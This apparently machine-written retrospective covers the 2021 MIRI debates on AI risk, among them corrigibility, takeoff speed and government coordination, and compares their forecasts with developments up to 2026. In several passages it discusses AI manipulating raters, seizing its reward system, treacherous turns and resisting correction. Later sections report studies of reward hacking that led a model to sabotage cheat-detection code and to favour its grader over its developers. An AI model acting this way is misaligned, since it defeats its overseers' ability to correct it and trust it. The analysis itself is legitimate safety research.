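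Shah realised that he had been using the word "corrigibility" differently from Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky, who had chosen the word from a set of suggestions, meant whatever would keep an AI from wanting to kill people who had built it slightly wrong. Shah meant a system that learns what people want instead of starting with a finished list, which he called "dialing in on goodness". Both kinds of system ask questions and accept changes early on, while the AI is still weak. A system with an unrelated goal would do the same if it calculated that resisting would get it shut down.

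Ngo objected that CIRL deserved no special credit, because AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, also gathers information and acts carefully until it knows more, though it learns about how to win. Shah agreed, and said he had only wanted to show that learning people's wishes is compatible with coherently pursuing a goal. Yudkowsky and Soares accepted that, but they had never found a similar result for corrigibility as they used the term. MIRI researchers had hoped in a 2015 paper to show that the conflict between corrigibility and goal pursuit was superficial, and Soares said they failed. Some designs from that period gave the AI a reason to talk people into shutting it down, and others led it to bet at absurd odds that nobody would shut it down.

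They also clarified Yudkowsky's claim that a plan can be dangerous even if the AI does not carry it out. Shah had taken him to mean that any sufficiently powerful plan is dangerous, whoever writes it. He asked whether a much smarter human could write a plan that helped aliens while leaving the aliens in control. Soares and Yudkowsky both said they could write one but wouldn't want to. The danger therefore came from the planner's motives, and reading the plan would offer little protection because a hostile planner would choose one that looked convincing. By 8 November both sides thought the main difficulty was getting a powerful system to care about the right thing at all, even when that thing is a process for finding out what people want. This was progress, but it did not settle how likely developers are to succeed.

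### Rockets and first tries

Shah said that he usually agreed with each of Yudkowsky's points as something people would have to solve to guarantee safety, but he could not see why people would almost certainly die without a solution. He offered an uncharitable reading, which he said he did not believe, that Yudkowsky and Soares had a "Murphy bias" and assumed the worst would happen unless somebody had an ironclad argument for safety.

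Yudkowsky thought the bias ran the other way. People's expected case for a project looks just like their best case, and the result is often worse than their worst case. He compared AI to rocketry, where the heat and strain are so large compared with what the materials can bear that a rocket can explode without any unusual mistake. Design errors also rarely turn out in the engineers' favor, as when steel proves stronger than expected. He thought alignment researchers had the early optimism that experience usually corrects, but that this time the first hard lesson would kill everyone.

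Shah offered to bet on whether alignment researchers would grow more pessimistic as their ideas failed, but withdrew the offer once it seemed that by failure Yudkowsky meant the end of the world. Soares gave the obvious reply to the story, that many things do work out easily and people forget them because they caused no trouble. The rocket comparison explains why a designer should expect trouble if AI training involves forces that push strongly towards disaster, but they were arguing about whether it does involve such forces.

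Shah thought the real disagreement might be over Yudkowsky's remark that people must succeed on the first try. In one sense this is plainly true, because people who build a superintelligence with the wrong goals and cannot control it do not get another attempt. The remark could also mean that experiments on weaker, controllable systems reveal almost nothing about a superintelligence. Shah mostly rejected that claim, but it would explain much of Yudkowsky's confidence. Shah could think of three arguments for it: the weaker systems might lack the core of generality, they might be cooperating only until a treacherous turn, or a fast takeoff might leave too little time to study the last safe systems.

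Yudkowsky did not defend the claim in that form. He said that early failures do teach something, and gave the example of the Dartmouth project of the 1950s, which failed to produce strong AI over a summer. Its researchers learned that the problem was harder than they had hoped, but not how to build AGI the following year. This position is reasonable but much weaker than the one Shah had described. If experiments on weaker systems teach people something, the chance of survival depends on how much they can learn in the time available, and Yudkowsky claimed little certainty about how long they would have.

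In MIRI's March 2022 question session, a reader asked why Yudkowsky seemed to describe a single coherent future while his opponents listed things that were merely possible. Shah answered that he spread his probability over many futures and saw no reason to settle on one. Soares replied that people who think this way can lose track of which properties are compatible. For example, showing that 14 is even and 7 is odd does not show that some number is both. He wanted Shah to describe one hopeful future in full detail. The request is fair, but it applies to both sides. When Shah asked in November 2021 which wrong goal the scaled-up MuZero would have, Yudkowsky could only offer to invent some "weird false specifics".

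### Why the goal would be a bad one

On 13 November Shah proposed a more specific training method called debate. Two copies of a network answer a question and argue with each other, a human judge picks the better answer, and training rewards the winner. The questions start with mathematics and facts, move on to subjects such as the minimum wage, and end with how to carry out a pivotal act. Yudkowsky supposed that the final answer would be an instruction to order certain proteins by email and mix them. He asked what the judges should do when each AI told them the other's plan was murderous. Shah said the judges would assess the reasoning behind a plan, which a well-trained system should be able to break down into steps they could follow.

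Yudkowsky expected a system trained in games and physical tasks to end the world before models trained on text alone learned to do engineering as well as a clever human. Shah thought text models would learn it eventually, but he agreed that the crude version of the method he had described would probably not succeed first.

Shah then asked what would go wrong if the method did work. Yudkowsky answered that a network cannot predict what scientists will write about new problems unless something inside it does science. Humans do science by pursuing goals, for instance by inventing calculus to predict the orbits of planets, and he doubted that a network would find a way to do it without goals. Shah agreed that such an AI would probably reason the same way. But he said that people pursue predictions for the sake of other things they want, so he still needed to know what the AI would ultimately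 want.

The next morning he set out his objection. He accepted that a powerful AI could cause a catastrophe if it had a bad goal, and his question was why it would have one. The answers he got described how capable the AI would be and then observed that, given a bad goal, it would plan to remove the humans in its way. That was circular. He listed four arguments that would not be circular, without endorsing them:

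- Only a tiny fraction of possible goals are good ones.
- Human feedback will describe the right goal imperfectly, and even small errors are fatal.
- An AI with a bad goal might behave well until it can safely stop.
- Humans, the one existing example, do not pursue what evolution selected them for.

Yudkowsky had run out of energy by then, and he was unhappy that the series would end on an unanswered question. He replied on 21 February 2022 with two kinds of reason. The first was that training a system to score well on a measure gives it goals that happened to produce good scores in training, rather than making the measure itself its goal. Pursuing those goals can stop producing good scores once the system is capable enough to act in very different circumstances. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans built Moon rockets without trying to maximise the number of their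 descendants.

The other argument was that even perfect learning would be fatal. People make systematic errors when they rate events as good or bad, and an AI that learns exactly what produces the ratings will learn those errors as part of its goal. It will also find that it can get higher ratings by manipulating the raters or seizing control of the rating system. Yudkowsky said that around 2001 he had proposed that an AI should learn people's true values from such data, but had never found a reliable way to do it.

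These two arguments avoid the circularity because they give reasons to expect a bad goal in the first place. They also complement each other, since one applies if training misses its target and the other applies if it hits. But both were already on Shah's list, and he had partly answered each the previous November. He argued that a future AGI would understand human concepts before anyone trained it on ratings, so training might only have to connect it to a concept it already had, whereas evolution had no existing concept of genetic fitness to work with. As for the raters' errors, he said people could use other AI systems to help them judge.

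Neither of Shah's points guarantees safety, and helpers that make the same mistakes as the raters would not be much use. Still, Yudkowsky's reply gives better support for the claim that an AI's goal will be somewhat wrong than for the claim that a somewhat wrong goal is fatal. Such a goal is fatal only if the AI pursues it hard enough to turn small errors into disasters and resists anyone who tries to fix them. Shah had said on 13 November that his relative optimism came mostly from doubting that AGI must be that coherent. That doubt seems to matter more than the circularity, but they never returned to it in the log.

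### Whether governments would act

Shah's remaining reason for hope was coordination, but he kept politics out of his discussion with Yudkowsky. Ngo had already raised the subject on 14 September. Yudkowsky's simplest prediction was that governments would do nothing useful in advance, as with the mortgage crisis of 2007. He put the chance of this at over 50% for any single government, such as the American or British one, and allowed that two cabinet officials somewhere might hold a high-level discussion. His best example of cooperation was the effort by the United States and the Soviet Union to avoid nuclear war, including the hotline between their leaders, and he doubted that modern governments could manage even that.

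If governments did react, Yudkowsky expected them to do the wrong thing in some unpredictable way. His example was the American regulator stopping hospitals from using their own Covid tests early in the pandemic. Ngo replied that Covid could equally teach that governments will restrict things at enormous cost to avoid harm. Yudkowsky called this absurdly optimistic and pointed out that the pandemic had not led to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Ngo said he meant to show how selectively Yudkowsky read the evidence, not to make a forecast. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not foreseen the lockdowns or even realised that they were an option.

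Yudkowsky used the same comparison with Tallinn a few days later, when they discussed whether an early AI disaster might serve as a warning. Covid had killed 600,000 Americans, he wrote, and American institutions had changed very little. He thought an AI would have to kill a lot of people very quickly before the regulator even considered approving vaccines faster. He also expected agencies to treat an AI disaster as they had treated the attacks of 11 September 2001, as a chance to demand more money and power. The vaccine example is awkward for him because Shulman had won a bet that Covid vaccines would be approved unusually fast. His argument is stronger on preparing for the next pandemic, which is closer to what AI would require.

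On 25 September Ngo tried to make the disagreement measurable in a document that MIRI later published with the others' comments. He ranked past efforts by how much competent power governments had applied to them. The ban on chemical and biological weapons came at the bottom, followed by the response to Covid. Climate policy and the Apollo programme, which employed 400,000 people at its peak, came higher, and the two world wars were at the top. He then guessed, as wild speculation, what three kinds of cooperation between the United States and China would take:

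| Joint action | Ngo's comparison |
|---|---|
| Stop any other country from becoming a leader in AI | Banning chemical and biological weapons |
| Enforce a ban on AI above some level of autonomy | Fighting climate change |
| Build AGI together in good faith | The Apollo programme |

Yudkowsky thought the first of these was far too low and put it closer to the First World War. Few people had wanted chemical weapons and nobody was making much money from them, whereas AI is profitable, and a ban would mean closing chip factories and computing centres in allied countries, probably under threat of military force. He also found it strange that Ngo ranked a joint project, which two governments could simply agree on, as harder than forcing rules on everyone else. The objection has some merit, but the two countries would need to trust each other far more to run a joint project than to hold others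 back.

Shulman agreed that an AI ban would be much harder than the ban on chemical weapons, which had little military value and which some countries used anyway. The biological weapons ban was a worse precedent, because the Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest such programme in history. But he saw an advantage that Yudkowsky had missed. If AGI needs far more computing power than people used in 2021, it needs the most advanced chips, and the world has only one supply chain for those. It runs through ASML, a Dutch company whose most advanced chip-making machines contain over 100,000 parts each. China had spent tens of billions of dollars trying and failing to build its own. Shulman guessed that if ASML and its suppliers vanished, the rest of the world could not replace them in two years but could in ten.

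This partly persuaded Yudkowsky, who now thought that controlling AI chips might take cooperation on the scale of the First World War rather than the Second. He still worried that other countries would copy the supply chain and that stopping them would require missile strikes. But Shulman's argument depends on the earlier dispute about progress. If a new algorithm could produce AGI with little computing power, as Yudkowsky thought possible, controlling chips would be much less effective.

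Ngo expected governments and wider society to put at least as much competent effort into AI risk as they had put into Covid, partly because clearer examples of misbehaving AI would make the danger easier to explain. But on reflection he thought his proposals would take too much competent effort to justify his initial optimism about AI governance. By the end of the debate he had moved about 15% of the way towards Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of the arguments about coordination. He found the arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he had expected.

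## How the series was received and how its claims have fared

### Readers and the question session

The series is 198,846 words long by LessWrong's count. In MIRI's question session of March 2022, one reader asked whether anyone would summarise it. Bensinger had written a few lines on each log and did not plan to do more. He preferred partial summaries in which readers worked out their own views to a complete but shallow one. Another reader considered condensing the logs into a short book, mostly by shortening the long search for a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky.

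Readers also found the debate too abstract. Yudkowsky had told Shah that he was one of the last people who knew how to say anything concrete, yet one reader came away less sure than before what "corrigibility" meant. Part of the vagueness was deliberate. In a discussion of scientific reasoning with Ngo, Yudkowsky said he had specific ideas about how to build AGI but would not share them. He argued that publishing a true theory of AGI would harm the world and that no sound argument could rest on a false one. He suggested that learning almost any details would make Ngo trust comparisons with biology less, so Ngo could change his mind in advance. Ngo answered that looking into the details of how humans diverged from chimpanzees had moved him away from Yudkowsky's position. The secrecy makes sense for someone who thinks a recipe for AGI would kill everyone, but it prevents readers from checking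 the most important part of the argument.

Yudkowsky's tone also drew complaints. One commenter had mixed feelings about his habit of matching what people said to a familiar pattern and responding to the pattern instead. Shah objected to the suggestion that other researchers left it to Yudkowsky to find the holes in their proposals. Shah said he tried to find the holes in his own proposals, and usually didn't ask Yudkowsky because he didn't expect a useful answer.

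The session's best exchange was about a rule Yudkowsky had stated to Shah, that any consistent story about how an AI works gives a less hopeful forecast than freely combining the properties one would like it to have. A commenter called Vaniver defended the rule with arithmetic. Half of all whole numbers are even and half are odd, so someone who treats the two properties as independent will conclude that a quarter of them are both, when none are. Shah replied that the same mistake can also produce an underestimate. Half of all whole numbers are even and a quarter are divisible by four, so treating these properties as independent suggests that one in eight is both, when the true figure is one in four.

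Vaniver and Shah both gave real examples. Vaniver cited plans for cultured meat that seemed to need tanks both much bigger and much smaller than existing ones. Shah cited OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. People had listed planning, teamwork and several other abilities as separate obstacles, but a standard training method produced them all. Shah accepted that searching through many schemes for one that looks good would bias someone towards optimism, but denied that he reasoned that way. Shah's arithmetic is right, so Yudkowsky's rule needs a separate reason to think that safety and usefulness conflict in AI.

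Another reader asked what the conversations were for, since nearly everyone involved already put the chance of catastrophe above 5%. In MIRI's session, Shah answered that he had wanted a better model of the problem, and that finding one that convinced him would have been worth more than the rest of his year's work. He couldn't point to particular changes in his views, but was confident he could now state Yudkowsky's position much better. Ngo had ended the debate about 15% of the way towards Yudkowsky's position. Working through what it would take to invent nanotechnology also made him more sympathetic to the idea of a sharp jump, though it made him expect AGI later.

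Readers of the log between Shulman and Yudkowsky checked some of its facts. One doubted Shulman's claim that Covid vaccines had arrived at record speed, because a vaccine for the 1957 influenza had taken about five months. Another replied that the claim holds if influenza is excluded, since the next fastest vaccine on a list of important ones had taken four years. LessWrong posts from January and March 2026 still link to the log, and one of them is a reply to objections to the intelligence explosion.

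### Smooth progress or jumps

GPT-4 was the first test of the disagreement, and Shulman's forecast was better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky had thought GPT-4 might improve on benchmarks as predicted and still seem hardly smarter than GPT-3 in conversation. After OpenAI released it in March 2023, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it was a bit smarter than he had thought the technology would scale to.

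Shulman had also said that a huge kink in performance on programming or Putnam problems would count for Yudkowsky's view if it came from one discovery and not from larger inputs. The nearest candidate is the reasoning model, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024. Such a model is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that its ordinary model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics contest, while the reasoning model o1 solved 74%. OpenAI also found that accuracy rose smoothly with the computing power used for training and for working through problems, so this apparent kink came at least partly from larger inputs, which Shulman had excluded.

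Broader measures show AI progress speeding up. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at the research organisation METR timed skilled people on software tasks, then found the length of task that each AI model could complete with a 50% success rate. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster from 2024. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and found that it had risen nearly twice as fast since early 2024 as in the two years before.

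In October 2026, Google DeepMind also reported that its internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate, although AI now wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published the following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, was less cautious and called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported.

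All this favours Shulman and Christiano, though extending the trend from before 2024 would have predicted too little progress. Christiano was too cautious about the International Mathematical Olympiad. He gave AI at most an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This is only modest evidence for Yudkowsky, since both men thought it unlikely. Smooth progress up to 2026 also does not rule out a sudden change later, because Yudkowsky's prediction was mainly about what happens once an AI can keep improving itself.

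### The mathematics of 2026

Yudkowsky had also doubted that models like GPT-3 could learn to do science. He was pretty sure that GPT-4 would not write reasonable and correct science papers, and slightly less sure that the same would be true of a GPT-5 that had GPT-3's architecture with more layers and more training. He was less certain about what people might achieve within five years by using such systems in any way they could. He suspected that a system that succeeded would have learned something deep.

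Those five years ended in autumn 2026. That May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane, as The Decoder reported. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Understanding AI described it in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). A computer can check the proof line by line, and the community that maintains the checking language certified it on 21 November.

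These results go well beyond rearranging sentences from the internet, which is roughly how Yudkowsky had described GPT-3's science, but they don't clearly contradict his forecast. He had made an exception for changes of architecture, and reasoning models differ from GPT-3 at least in how developers train them. He had also made an exception for mathematics. Ngo had guessed that mathematics, like Go, would yield to shallow methods, and Yudkowsky had the same sense. In his comments on Ngo's written case, which MIRI published along with remarks from Shulman, Yudkowsky said he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended, but he considered designing nanomachinery a different order of problem.

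The proof also tests the odds that Christiano and Yudkowsky gave in 2021. Christiano's one in three and Yudkowsky's 40% or 65% were for nearly the same event if Yudkowsky expected little economic growth before the end of the world. In that case, Yudkowsky gave the event between 1.2 and 2 times the probability that Christiano did, and the proof favours him by that factor. The comparison is rough, partly because Alpöge guided the early stages of the work.

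Another of Yudkowsky's guesses has fared worse. Ngo had asked how good at science an AI could become through training alone, without much general intelligence. Yudkowsky suspected that the limit lay below the level of a village idiot, which Ngo called a strong prediction. If the systems of 2026 lack the core of generality, training has taken them much further than Yudkowsky expected. If they have it, it has existed for at least some months without the rapid climb to superintelligence that was supposed to follow. He can still answer that the present period is the slide, which he had allowed might last a couple of years, though that answer will be harder to give in 2028.

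### Spending, users and growth

Shulman predicted in 2021 that the use of AI chips would keep growing at enormous rates and that the buyers would gain more than they spent. He pointed to the market value of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, which had risen more than fiftyfold since 2014. The first half of the prediction has come true. In October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. Fortune reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, much of it for AI data centres, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. The second half is less certain, because the building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, as The Next Web reported the same month.

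In the 2021 log, Yudkowsky said he could invent cheerful scenarios if he needed one for a science-fiction story, such as a near future in which billions of people used AI every day and it had created trillions of dollars of value. He said such scenarios had little record of coming true. More than a billion people now use AI, which is much closer to the number in his scenario than he expected.

The International Monetary Fund put world economic growth in 2025 at a little over 3%, which is about normal. Christiano's slow takeoff requires output to double in four years, or grow about 19% a year. So far, growth has matched Yudkowsky's prediction to Ngo that world GDP would "continue largely undisturbed" while companies used narrow AI to make easy money.

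In software, a large gain in one task can shrink before it reaches the wider economy. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about Amazon's warehouses. But people still have to review the code, decide what to build and find someone who wants it, and Yudkowsky's story about permits and house-building covers obstacles created by regulators, not these.

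Yudkowsky's forecast of total output has held up better, while Shulman was closer on where companies would use AI. As Shulman expected, software firms adopted it early and at scale in their own work, so its use was not limited to the companion apps that Yudkowsky kept using as his example. Low growth in 2026 is so far only weak evidence against Shulman, because he expected the economic impact to accelerate as AI became able to manage its own introduction and depended less on people to fill the gaps. The evidence against him would be stronger if AGI arrived while growth was still near 3%.

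### When transformative AI will arrive

Cotra's 2020 report put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050. In August 2022 she moved her own median about ten years earlier, to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030. In a November 2023 LessWrong discussion, her median for AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs was 13 years away, or about 2036. Because the definitions differ, the shift from 2040 to 2036 may overstate how much her view changed.

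Yudkowsky said in 2021 that Cotra's dates were too late, and so far he has been right. Scott Alexander concluded in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that most of her report's assumptions had held up well, but that it had badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. This error in one of the model's inputs is partly what Yudkowsky had warned about. But his stronger claim, that the quantities in the model were almost no help, looks wrong after five years in which AI improved largely because developers spent more on computing.

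Karnofsky's defence of the report as a soft upper bound has also held up, partly because it claimed little, since a bound of about 2050 is compatible with any earlier date. None of this shows when transformative AI will arrive. If progress stalls for twenty years, the original median could still prove to be the better estimate.

### What training makes models pursue

Researchers can now use experiments to study parts of Shah's question about why a powerful AI would have a bad goal. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that the grader scoring its work rewarded one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, and observed which it followed. The later versions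 followed the grader more often, so more training had pushed the model towards satisfying the source of its reward.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how learning to cheat affects a model's other behaviour in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting removed most of the wider misbehaviour, though the model still cheated.

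Both studies support Yudkowsky's claim that training can produce aims the developers did not intend. They especially support his second argument, that a system which learns exactly what earns high ratings will learn to serve the rating process. The Anthropic result also supports Shah's claim that people would find the bad cases and train on them, since an easy fix worked once the researchers understood the cause. Neither study tests whether a slightly wrong goal is fatal. Christiano explained the difficulty in the 2022 question session, saying that alignment methods that fail to scale typically work until the system can overpower or outsmart its overseers. Experiments on models that people still control cannot settle what happens after that. Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In one UK government evaluation, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2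 considered the possibility in 96% of cases.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Shah has publicly changed his position much. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, which argues that developers grow AI systems without being able to choose what the systems will want. Shah, by then a leader of safety research at Google DeepMind, was the first author of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The paper assumes that capabilities will not jump sharply relative to computing power and research effort, so developers will have time to test their methods on weaker systems. It proposes training models better, with AI systems helping people to judge the models' work, and monitoring and restricting models in case the training has failed. The second proposal resembles measures Shah discussed in 2021, which would gain time without solving the problem.

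### Governments

Yudkowsky had expected governments to do nothing more useful than perhaps have two cabinet officials discuss AI, but by autumn 2026 two presidents had taken it up. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should stay under human control. The American Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

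After an earlier summit in September, the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. If the channel works, Yudkowsky was too pessimistic when he doubted that modern governments could manage even a hotline.

Shulman had suggested a less hopeful precedent, the 1972 treaty on biological weapons, which had no means of verification. He told Ngo and Yudkowsky that the AI equivalent would be a pleasant, unenforced statement of safety principles, which everyone would sign before building AGI dangerously anyway. Yudkowsky found this "INCREDIBLY PLAUSIBLE". The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, looks much like the statement Shulman described. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but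 The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Governments have used the chip supply chain, which Shulman described, as a point of control. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. This shows that a government will use that control even at some cost to its own companies. But the United States acted to stay ahead of a rival, and a country with that aim has little reason to slow its own developers.

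Yudkowsky also ruled out a vast shift in popular and elite opinion against AI. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. This shift is real but not vast, and concern about AI covers jobs and misinformation as well as extinction.

The record up to late 2026 favours Yudkowsky on binding action, though Ngo was closer on whether leaders would take up the subject at all. Talks that are a few weeks old are little evidence of what governments will do after a serious accident, or once they understand better what they need to control. Ngo had used nuclear weapons to make this point. He said a pessimist in the 1930s could have predicted that people would be building bombs in their back yards within thirty years of the first one, and he doubted that he would have had a convincing answer. Yudkowsky agreed that nuclear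 weapons had gone surprisingly well, but said that nobody had an incentive to start a nuclear war.
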